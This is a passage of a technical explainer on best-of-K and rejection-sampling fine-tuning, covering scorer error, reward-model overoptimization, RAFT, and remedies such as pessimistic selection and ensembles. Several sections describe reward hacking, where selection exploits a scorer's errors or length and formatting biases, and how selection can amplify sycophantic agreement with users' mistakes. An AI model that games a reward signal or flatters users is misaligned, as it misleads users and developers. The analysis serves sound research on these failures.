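A developer can imitate a verifier by keeping every answer whose score exceeds a threshold. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are good, and that the scorer passes 90% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 90 of the 100 good ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 bad ones. Half of the training data is therefore bad, even though the scorer classifies 90% of answers correctly.

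The share of kept answers that are good depends heavily on how often the model succeeds. Suppose the scorer passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If half of the model's answers are good, 90% of the kept answers are good, but if only one in a hundred is good, that share falls to 8%. Sampling more answers doesn't change these proportions. At a 10% success rate, passing every good answer would raise the good share only from 50% to 53%, while cutting the pass rate for bad answers from 10% to 1% would raise it to 91%.

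The number of prompts that survive can be a misleading measure of selection quality. With eight samples per prompt, this scorer drops only 20% of prompts, while a perfect verifier drops 43%, so the scorer produces a larger dataset despite selecting less accurately. Half of that data is bad, but it would still improve a model whose samples were initially 10% good, if training reproduced the data faithfully. The danger is greater when the scorer's mistakes share a pattern, because the model can learn that pattern.

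*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference answer helps language models judge whether solutions to reasoning problems are correct. Half the solutions in the test set were correct. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was right 95.8% of the time when it could see the reference answer and 78.9% when it could not. If its errors fell equally on right and wrong solutions, and 10% of a model's solutions were correct, about 72% of the solutions it passed would be correct with the reference and 29% without. The reward models in the study, which had no reference, picked the correct solution from a pair at most 78% of the time. All these problems have definite answers, so the results don't show how well models judge stories or letters.

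Verifiers also make mistakes. In the same study, a widely used rule-based program for checking mathematical answers was right only 67% of the time, with 86% accuracy on plain numbers and 52% on text answers. A learned judge with a reference answer can therefore be the better verifier. The important difference between scorers is whether they have a reference to check against.

A scorer can also measure a real property of the samples and still barely improve selection. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a test on 512 grade-school mathematics questions, with 32 samples per question. The model's single answers were correct 20.9% of the time. Selecting with a perfect verifier raised this to 77.2%, the share of questions with at least one correct sample. Selecting with a checker of answer format alone raised it only to 21.3%.

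Direct evidence on how bad examples affect the trained model is less clear. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B, each on 5,000 of the model's own programming solutions chosen in a different way. All the copies got worse at solving problems on the first attempt. The copy trained on solutions that had passed good tests declined least, and it improved when given five or ten attempts. But randomly chosen solutions harmed first attempts more than solutions known to be wrong did, which is hard to explain by correctness alone.

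### Selecting within and across prompts

So far the comparison has mostly been between answers to the same prompt. A developer can also pool the answers to all prompts and keep the top share overall, or keep everything above a threshold. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to four answers for each of three prompts:

| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
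| Limerick | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Cover letter | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Bedtime story | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Keeping the best answer per prompt gives one limerick, one story and one cover letter. Keeping the top three answers overall gives two limericks and one story, and a score threshold of 1.0 keeps three limericks and two stories. Under either pooled rule, the model would not be trained on any cover letters.

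That might be reasonable if the cover letters really were worse. But this kind of reward model learns only differences within a prompt, so adding 2 to all four cover-letter scores would fit its training data equally well. The selection would then change as follows:

| Rule | Kept with the original scores | Kept after adding 2 to the cover letters |
|---|---|---|
| Best per prompt | 1 limerick, 1 letter, 1 story | 1 limerick, 1 letter, 1 story |
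| Top three overall | 2 limericks, 0 letters, 1 story | 1 limerick, 2 letters, 0 stories |
| At least 1.0 | 3 limericks, 0 letters, 2 stories | 3 limericks, 3 letters, 2 stories |

Only the per-prompt rule gives the same result both times. With the pooled rules, an arbitrary feature of the reward model determines which tasks the language model is trained on.

Dong and colleagues considered pooling for RAFT, which would mean drawing one answer for each prompt in a large batch and keeping the highest-scoring 1/K of the answers. Pooling uses samples more efficiently, but they ranked answers within each prompt instead because scores for different prompts may not be comparable. They also tested RAFT with noisy scores. In one version, they chose a fifth of the prompts at random, shifted all the scores for each of these prompts by the same amount, and added random noise to each answer's score. RAFT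 still performed well, since a shift that applies to a whole prompt cannot change the ranking within it. PPO learned more slowly with noisy scores and ended with a lower true reward.

Per-prompt selection requires a scorer that can rank answers to the same prompt. A high correlation between scores and quality over a whole dataset doesn't guarantee this, because the scorer may only have learned which prompts are easy. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same top score, selection is random and the expected quality is 0.74.

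The advantage of a score threshold over best-of-K is that it can reject every answer to a prompt. *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel* (2025) uses a threshold to build preference data for models that answer questions about images, keeping a preferred answer only if a panel of models scores it at 0.85 or more. But a threshold requires a given score to indicate the same answer quality for every prompt.

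Rho and Lee let labelers reject all the answers they see. The reward model then learns a zero point for each prompt, so a positive score means that people would accept the answer more often than they would reject everything on offer. The standard can be higher for a factual question than for a creative one. When Rho and Lee used this score to decide whether to show an answer at all, it cut unacceptable answers by 70% compared with ordinary best-of-K. The same cutoff could filter training data, but most preference datasets lack the labels it needs.

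Another possibility is to collect comparisons between answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory allows this and that it can make the labels more accurate, because two answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than two answers to the same one. Such labels would also put the scores for different prompts on a common scale. But people may not be able to judge consistently whether a limerick is better than a cover letter, so this seems more promising for similar prompts.

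Without either kind of label, a developer can still use the gap between the winner's score and the average score for the same prompt, which doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount. In the example, the winning cover letter scores 0.9 above its prompt's average, and the winning limerick only about 0.5 above. Dropping prompts with small gaps would remove some cases where best-of-K selects on noise, but a large gap does not show that the winner is acceptable.

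Whichever rule a developer chooses, it is easy to test whether the scores are helping. Lambert's book chapter *Rejection Sampling* recommends training a second model on randomly selected answers, with the same number per prompt or the same number overall. If the model trained on high-scoring answers does no better than this control, either the reward model's scores don't separate better answers from worse ones or the samples contain nothing worth selecting.

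## How hard an imperfect scorer can be optimized

A reward model that beats random selection still makes mistakes. Best-of-K is more likely to pick an answer if the reward model overrates it, so the winners are on average worse than their scores suggest. Depending on the kind of error, stronger selection either improves the answers by less than the scores indicate or makes them worse.

### Random errors

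Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus random noise, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest-scoring of 32 answers is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it raises the score by about 2.9. On average, half of that gain is noise, so true quality rises by only about 1.5.

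In general, under these assumptions,

gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this relationship and calls the shortfall regressional, as in regression to the mean. If the noise had three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the gain in score would be a gain in quality.

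A scorer as noisy as the one in the first example would rank 75% of random pairs correctly. That accuracy is not unusually low. RAFT's reward model agreed with people on 75.8% of pairs, though some of the disagreements were probably the people's mistakes.

With noise of this kind, quality rises half as fast as the score, but it never falls, however large K gets. Quality did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so real scorers must also have errors of another kind.

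### Rare but large errors

Now suppose the scorer is perfect except for one flaw. One answer in 1,000 is terrible, three standard deviations below average, and the scorer puts it above everything else. Best-of-K returns a terrible answer whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^K:

| K | Chance of returning a terrible answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
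| 8 | 0.8% | 1.4 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.0 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 1.5 |
| 1,024 | 64.1% | −0.8 |

Quality peaks around K = 70, and by K = 1,024 the selected answers are worse than single random draws. Yet this scorer ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly. The noisy scorer ranks only 75% correctly, but increasing K never makes its selected answers worse. Accuracy on ordinary pairs, the usual test of a reward model, is therefore a poor guide to performance under strong selection.

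Scoring errors can lower the quality of the selected answer even if they don't favour bad answers. Suppose the scorer adds 10 points to one answer in 100, regardless of its quality. The selected answer's average quality is then about 1.5 at K = 32 but only 0.8 at K = 200, because at K = 200 the winner is usually one of the two or so answers that got the bonus. Heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, has a similar effect. At large K the winner is mostly the answer with the largest error, and its average quality falls back toward that of a single draw. It can't fall below that level if the errors are independent of quality. Selection does worse than chance only if the scorer favours answers that are worse than average.

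Large errors are to be expected among rare answers, because a reward model learns from pairs of typical answers, which do little to correct its scores for unusual ones. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the model may keep giving longer answers higher scores past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues call this kind of failure extremal and think it causes most of the decline they measured.

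### Measuring the decline

Collecting enough human judgements for precise measurements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used each proxy to select answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter language model and scored those answers with the gold model.

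The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-K, this formula fitted the results:

gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the formula using values of K up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it up to K = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it held.

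The slope of this curve is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). The gain falls back to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the value of d at the peak and four times the KL divergence.

Suppose the peak for some proxy is at K = 32, which is 2.5 nats. The gain would then vanish at 10 nats, or a K of about 60,000. The curve is fairly flat around the peak. The gain is three quarters of its maximum at both half and one and a half times the peak's distance d, which here correspond to K values of about 4 and 750. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is would lose little by choosing a small K, which also takes less compute.

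The two terms roughly match the two kinds of error. With normally distributed scores, the gain from best-of-K is roughly proportional to d, and regressional error only makes the line less steep. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between the proxy score's slope and the constant a to regressional error, and most of b to extremal error. Larger proxies had a smaller b. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance.

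A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion one, since it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

When the researchers trained models with PPO against the same proxies, a different formula fitted: d × (a − b × ln d). PPO moved the model much further in KL divergence for the same improvement, and also took longer to overoptimize. The two methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although PPO reached a somewhat higher gold score at its peak. A KL divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too small or too large for another.

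The best-of-K results concern selection at answer time, because the language model did not change. The PPO results concern a model trained by reinforcement learning, not on selected answers. The gold model is also a convenient substitute for people, since it labelled every pair without noise and shared its architecture with the proxies. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out another source of error, the difference between what labelers choose and what people actually want.

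Later researchers found the same rise and fall under other conditions. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the pattern with openly available models. They also tested proxies trained with a quarter of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human labelers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, replaced the gold model with an answer key and still saw a decline, so the effect is evidently not just a result of using one reward model to judge another. They drew solutions to the GSM8K grade-school problems from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected among them with the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST reward model. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by K = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

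### RAFT with noisy and weak scorers

The results so far don't show how fine-tuning on the selected answers affects a model. Dong and colleagues tested this for RAFT in two small experiments, one with random errors and one with weak reward models.

In the earlier test with noisy scores, noise with a standard deviation of 1 hurt PPO but barely affected RAFT. RAFT, with K = 32, held up fairly well even when the researchers shifted the scores of individual answers instead of whole prompts.

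The earlier arithmetic helps explain this. The starting model's best-of-8 and best-of-32 answers had average scores of 2.48 and 3.43. If scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation among answers to the same prompt is about 1.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would reduce the gain from selection by only about a sixth, so the answers selected from 32 would average about 2.9 instead of 3.4. That is still far better than what the model usually wrote. PPO, by contrast, uses the size of each score to update both the language model and the critic, so noise disturbs both.

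Random scoring errors mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts, but consistent ones do not. Suppose half of a model's answers have some useless trait, and the scorer adds half a standard deviation to their scores. If the highest-scoring of K = 32 answers is selected for each prompt, about three quarters of the selected answers will have the trait. Fine-tuning readily picks up what the selected answers share, so the trained model will probably show the trait more often too. Ranking the answers does not protect against this kind of error, because the error shifts their order in the same direction every time.

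In the second experiment, Dong and colleagues trained two weaker reward models, based on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion, and treated their usual 3-billion-parameter model as the gold model. They then ran both RAFT, with K = 16, and PPO against each weaker model. In every case the gold model's score rose and then fell, while the weaker model's score kept rising or levelled off.

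With the GPT-2 scorer, RAFT reached a much higher peak than PPO on both scores, but its gold score then dropped sharply. With the GPT-Neo scorer, the peak was only slightly higher than PPO's, and the drop was much smaller. RAFT therefore seems to make better use of a weak scorer than PPO, but only if the developer stops training in time. The gold score usually started to fall when the weak scorer's score was levelling off, so Dong and colleagues suggest stopping early. This conflicts somewhat with their usual practice of training until the score has levelled off for three rounds.

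These training curves come from a few runs, and the gold model was only the reward model that disagreed with people on one pair in four. But unlike the best-of-K measurements, they show overoptimization in a model fine-tuned on selected answers.

### How large K should be

Theory can say something about where the peak lies. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare the answers that best-of-K selects with those of some better model that the developer would like to match. They assume that true rewards lie between 0 and R, and they measure the scorer's error ε as the root of its mean squared error on the starting model's ordinary answers. Leaving out constant factors, they show that best-of-K falls short of the better model by at most

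R × C × ln(R/ε) / K + ε × √K.

C stands for coverage. It is the better model's probability of giving an answer divided by the starting model's, averaged over the better model's answers. A large C means the starting model rarely writes what the better model would.

The first term shrinks as K grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, because best-of-K can make any one answer up to K times as likely. If the scorer's errors are all on the answers whose probability rises most, the mean squared error among the winners can be K times that among ordinary answers, and the root mean squared error can be √K times as large.

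The two terms balance at a K of roughly

(R × C × ln(R/ε) / ε)^(2/3).

With R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.1, the best K is about 40. With a scorer that has a tenth of the error, it is about 280. The theorem doesn't fix the constants, so these figures illustrate how the best K changes and aren't recommendations. At K = 100 and ε = 0.1, the second term alone is 1, the whole range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing.

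Even at the ideal K, best-of-K can fall short by an amount proportional to ε^(2/3), where ε is the scorer's error, whereas the best possible method's shortfall is proportional to ε. If the error drops to an eighth, the worst-case shortfall drops to a quarter with best-of-K and to an eighth with the best method. Huang and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that raising K helps find better answers but also loosens the only limit on how hard the scorer can be optimized.

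Their remedy separates the two. It is a form of strict rejection sampling, with a random acceptance step:

1. Draw K answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) over all the answers equals β, a number the developer has chosen.
3. Go through the answers in turn and accept each with probability (score − λ) / (R − λ), or zero if it scores below the cutoff. Return the first one accepted.

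For four equally likely answers with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, with R = 3 and β = 1, the cutoff is 2/3 and the acceptance probabilities are 0%, 14%, 57% and 100%. The method returns the top answer 58% of the time, the second 33% and the third 8%. Best-of-K with a large K would return the top answer nearly every time, even if its score were a mistake. With this method, the top answer becomes at most about 2.3 times as likely as before, however many answers the developer draws. A smaller β brings the method closer to best-of-K.

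Huang and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible rate if β is right, and that its guarantee doesn't get worse as K grows. They call the approach pessimistic because it avoids relying on high scores for answers the starting model rarely gives. They tested it with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. On GSM8K, these were the changes in accuracy compared with single answers, with margins of error of about 1:

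| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The pessimistic method clearly helped with the weakest scorer and made little difference with the two strongest. Many of the differences on other tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the pessimistic method, because the researchers picked its best β but left K at 8,192 for best-of-K. A very large K isn't always harmful, since the stronger scorers, Llama-RM and Armo-RM, still raised accuracy by more than 12% at a K far above what most developers would use.

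Huang and colleagues explain the small differences by pointing out that Best-of-K achieves the best rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when no single answer is vastly more likely under the better model than under the starting model. This is usually true when answers are either right or wrong, because the ideal model can spread its choices evenly over all the right ones. They expect a larger difference when quality comes in degrees, as it does in most writing tasks, but did not establish this in these tests.

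### Judging by wins instead of rewards

A member of that team soon co-wrote a more favourable analysis of best-of-K, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). They argue that average true reward is the wrong measure for most tasks without an answer key, because people compare answers and nobody observes a numerical reward. Multiplying all the scores by 10 would greatly change the squared error but not which answer wins. They therefore measure the win rate, the probability that the selected answer is truly better than a fresh one from the starting model, with ties counting half. They measure the scorer's error as the share of random pairs it ranks wrongly, written ε_pw.

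By this standard, the shortfall of best-of-K is at most about

K × ε_pw × ln(1/ε_pw) + a coverage term that shrinks as K grows.

They also prove that best-of-K with the right K has the best possible guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor, of any method that works by sampling and scoring. They show that the method of Huang and colleagues can do much worse on win rate.

The two papers are consistent because they measure failure differently. In the worst cases that Huang and colleagues construct, a few rare answers have a very high true reward, so a method that misses them loses a lot of reward on average. Missing them hardly affects the win rate, because a slightly better answer and a vastly better one each count as one win. The right measure depends on the task. The win rate is probably closer to what developers care about for ordinary chat, but for condolence letters it treats a slightly clumsy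 sentence and the wrong name as equally bad if both lose the comparison.

Being optimal also doesn't mean that best-of-K will work well. If a scorer ranks 24% of pairs wrongly, as RAFT's reward model does, the first term reaches about 1 at K = 3. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is empty beyond that point. With 1% of pairs wrong, the guarantee becomes empty at about K = 22. In practice, best-of-K often works much better than the guarantee implies, presumably because real errors are rarely arranged in the worst possible way. The proof also assumes a single true ranking of the answers, which may not exist when competent judges disagree.

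Sriraman and Block agree that too large a K still causes overoptimization, so they choose at random among the top-scoring 1/M of the answers instead of always taking the best. With M = 64 and K = 6,400, for example, they pick one of the top 100. No answer can then become much more than M times as likely, no matter how large K is. In the earlier example with one terrible answer in 1,000, this method would return a terrible answer about 6% of the time at any large K, and average quality would settle at about 2.2, compared with best-of-K's peak of 2.0 before it collapsed.

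This is simpler than Huang and colleagues' method because it requires no cutoff calculation or acceptance step, but the developer still has to choose M, which is no easier than choosing K. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-K to remain the usual choice when nobody needs to raise K without limit. They also note that best-of-K with a well-chosen K mostly outperformed the pessimistic method in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

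Both papers study selection at answer time. Sriraman and Block's rule would be easy to use for fine-tuning, since it resembles keeping the best two of eight answers, but they report no experiments.

### Making the scorer more cautious

Another approach keeps best-of-K but lowers the least trustworthy scores. Coste and colleagues did this with an ensemble of five reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

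Suppose the five reward models give answer A scores of 3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9 and 0.2, and answer B scores of 2.2, 2.3, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.2. A has the higher average, 2.4 compared with 2.2 for B. But the two cautious rules both choose B. The first compares the lowest scores, which are 0.2 for A and 2.1 for B. The second subtracts half the variance from the average, which leaves 1.8 for A and 2.2 for B.

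Coste and colleagues used proxies with 44 million parameters to select among up to 12,500 answers, then scored the selected answers with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Compared with the average single proxy, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% when the training labels were clean and up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization. Plain averaging did overoptimize with the noisy labels, since one very high score can pull up the average.

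The 75% figure is for K = 12,500, where a single proxy has already lost much of its earlier gain, so the advantage over a single proxy with a well-chosen K would be smaller. Five models with the same pretraining and data are also likely to share some mistakes, and an error common to all five produces no disagreement. Ensembles seem to help most with the random part of a scorer's error, which fine-tuning on many prompts already reduces.

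For PPO, the cautious ensembles reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) removed it. With a single proxy, removing it took a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Because PPO trains the model, this result is somewhat encouraging for fine-tuning on answers that an ensemble selects, but Coste and colleagues did not test that directly.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune a single reward model to score more cautiously. At each step, they use the current reward model to select the best of K answers, then adjust it to lower the selected answers' scores relative to those of ordinary answers. The loss also includes the usual penalty for disagreeing with people's choices, which keeps the reward model from lowering good answers' scores indiscriminately. High scores that the preference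 data don't support tend to fall. On a task of summarizing online posts, the share of best-of-K summaries that beat human-written ones rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also used PPO to train a model against the cautious reward model without a KL penalty, and it performed well despite moving far from the starting model.

Yu and colleagues instead estimate how unfamiliar each answer is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the language model's ordinary answers. Its predictions are good for answers like those and poor for unusual ones, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the score. All of their tests concern selection at answer time. These are the accuracies at K = 512, including a version that ignores the reward model's score and simply picks the most familiar answer:

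| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty undid the damage from a large K and raised the peak accuracy from 79.3% to 82.6%. The small network, trained only on GSM8K problems, also helped on the other two sets. On those sets, ignoring the reward model's score altogether worked best, which suggests that the reward model was doing more harm than good.

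Yu and colleagues consider the method of Huang and colleagues too conservative because it discourages all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their own penalty, which lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers, has a related weakness. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th, probably because it didn't follow the required format. Familiarity is a useful sign of quality when good solutions tend to look alike. But when the task is to write a short story, an unusual answer may be a mistake or the best one, and the penalty would count against it either way.

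## When the scorer rewards surface features

In an earlier version of their dialogue experiment, Dong and colleagues used a reward model that gave higher scores to replies containing emoji or the "#" sign. RAFT kept selecting those replies, and the language model soon began inserting both symbols at random in its answers. The researchers noticed the problem because the selected answers were quickly becoming less varied. After the ranking step, they added a filter that either removed the symbols from the selected answers or deleted the answers that contained them.

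The repair was easy because RAFT finishes choosing its training examples before it trains on them. After each ranking step, the developer can read about two thousand chosen answers, count features that recur in them, and edit them. PPO produces no such list of examples to imitate, because it learns from good and bad samples alike. But the developer still has to know what to look for. Emoji in the middle of sentences are easy to notice. If a model agrees with its users slightly too often, however, each answer looks normal on its own, and the model's diversity statistics might not change.

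### From people's choices to the model's habits

Reward models often learn to reward surface features from the preference data. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that fitting a simple reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features. Suppose bold text is one of these features, and when only one of two answers uses it, people choose that answer 60% of the time. If the answers are otherwise equally good on average, the best-fitting model adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, to the score of an answer with bold text.

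That is small compared with the standard deviation of about 1.5 points among answers to the same prompt in RAFT's main test, but the error is consistent, so it does not cancel out over many prompts. If half of the model's answers use bold text, about 60% of the winners will use it at K = 8 and about 64% at K = 32. The next round starts from a model that uses bold text more often.

People may also have picked the bold answers for another reason, such as better organization. If the two features always occur together in the training pairs, the reward model cannot separate them and may reward bold text even in badly organized answers.

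Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how little data it takes to create such a bias. They deleted every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected one was the same answer without it. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold text in otherwise identical answers rose from 57.5% to 88.0%, and its preference for lists rose from 51.0% to 77.5% (50% is neutral). The deletions made this easier because no remaining pairs contradicted the added ones, so a dataset with mixed evidence would probably be harder to bias.

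### Length

In the data that Dong and colleagues used, the preferred replies were on average 7% longer than the rejected ones. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation, across 4,000 answers, between length and the score from a reward model trained on the same kind of Anthropic data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 on three other datasets. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after PPO training, only 2% of the rise in score remained on WebGPT's questions, so nearly all of it had come from longer answers. For dialogue 27% remained, and for technical questions 53%.

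A small example shows how a length bonus changes what the model learns. Someone asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer, and the reward model adds 0.01 points per word to each answer's true quality:

| Answer | Words | True quality | Length bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes, and how long it keeps | 20 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| B: also how to cool and reheat it | 60 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
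| C: the same advice, with every point made twice | 150 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| D: the same again, plus a history of frozen food | 220 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

B is the best answer, but the reward model scores C highest, so C becomes the training example. C is plausible enough that a developer skimming the kept data would probably let it through.

Best-of-K selection transfers this bias. In *RRM* (2024), an ordinary reward model selected longer answers than a debiased one, both from 8 samples and from 64. RAFT's results are less clear. In the runs without a KL penalty, its answers were 0.5% to 11% longer than the starting model's. At a temperature of 0.85, the increase shrank from 8% at K = 8 to 3% at K = 32, whereas a strong length bias would make it grow. However, the researchers capped answers at 128 tokens, and some of the starting model's published examples already break off mid-sentence,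 so there was little room for longer ones.

Reward models can also be biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had a language model pad correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477, and checked how often five reward models ranked each version above a wrong solution. An older reward model ranked the correct solution first more often when it was padded. Several newer ones did so less often, sometimes ranking a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. A developer therefore has to measure whether a particular reward model favors long or short answers before correcting its bias.

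### Formatting

Zhang and colleagues collected answers with a given kind of formatting, removed the formatting, and asked several scorers to choose between the two versions. These are the shares of pairs in which each scorer chose the formatted version, with ties counting half:

| Scorer | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
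| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

Two of the three reward models among these scorers marked answers down for emoji, so the fault in RAFT's early reward model is not universal. The preference for bold text is closer to universal, and people share it to some extent. In about 50,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers, the preferred answers more often had bold text and lists, but GPT-4's preference for such features was generally stronger. A reward model trained on GPT-4's preference labels may therefore learn more of the bias than one trained on labels from people.

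Zhang and colleagues report that best-of-K selection easily exploits a reward model's formatting preferences, because changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its quality. They also trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For each prompt, they sampled five answers and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The trained models used more bold text and lists than the starting model, even when the formatted examples had been removed from the reward model's training data. RAFT samples and ranks answers in the same way, but DPO also pushes the model away from the lower-scoring answer, so the size of the effect may differ in RAFT.

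### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is putting agreement with users ahead of accuracy or sound judgment. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) lists this result alongside many later ones.

Fein and colleagues measured this in their five reward models. They kept only questions for which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to the prompt. With that change, the reward models favored the suggested answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The oldest model had the highest rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58%.

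In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested how best-of-K selection affects agreement with users' mistakes. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. As K grew, best-of-K selected agreeing answers more often on those prompts and less often on the rest. Whether selection makes a model more sycophantic overall therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

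Shapira and colleagues also give an exact formula. If no two answers tie, best-of-K changes the share of agreeing answers by

K × Cov(agreement, F(y)^(K−1)),

where agreement is 1 or 0 and F(y), as before, is the share of answers that score below y. At large K, only the top scores matter, so a comparison of averages can mislead. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user and all of these score 1. The other half agree, and most of them score 0, but one in five is so warmly worded that it scores 3. Corrections have the higher average, 1.0 against 0.6. With K = 2, selection cuts the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 35%. With K = 8 it raises that share to 57%, and with K = 32 to 97%, because a larger sample nearly always contains one of the warm answers.

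Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, because people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. The data behind RAFT's reward model meets this condition, since Anthropic's crowdworkers judged replies to their own messages, but nobody seems to have tested the conjecture on that data.

### Confident tone

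Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When they hedged the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the unhedged one higher, which is the opposite of what's needed to train an assistant that admits doubt.

Evidence that this bias reaches the language model is weaker than for the other three, and none of it comes from best-of-K selection. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against one of these five reward models using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt. The model's average stated confidence on trivia questions went from 0.81 before training to 0.80 after. One possible reason is that the model rarely hedges, so all K answers to a prompt sound equally sure and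 the bias can't affect which ones score higher.

### Correcting the scores

The emoji filter appears to be the only remedy discussed here that anyone has tried in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Researchers have tested the others with best-of-K at answer time, with other training methods, or only on benchmarks for reward models.

The simplest correction for length is to subtract points for each word. In the rice example, deducting 0.01 points per word makes B win, as it should, but deducting 0.03 makes the shortest answer, A, win. The right deduction has to be estimated from data, and it is easy to use the wrong comparison. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that fits a curve of score against length over a whole dataset and subtracts it. With answers to all prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward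 models. But best-of-K only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On grade-school mathematics, the average accuracy of best-of-64 fell from 62.1% to 61.2%.

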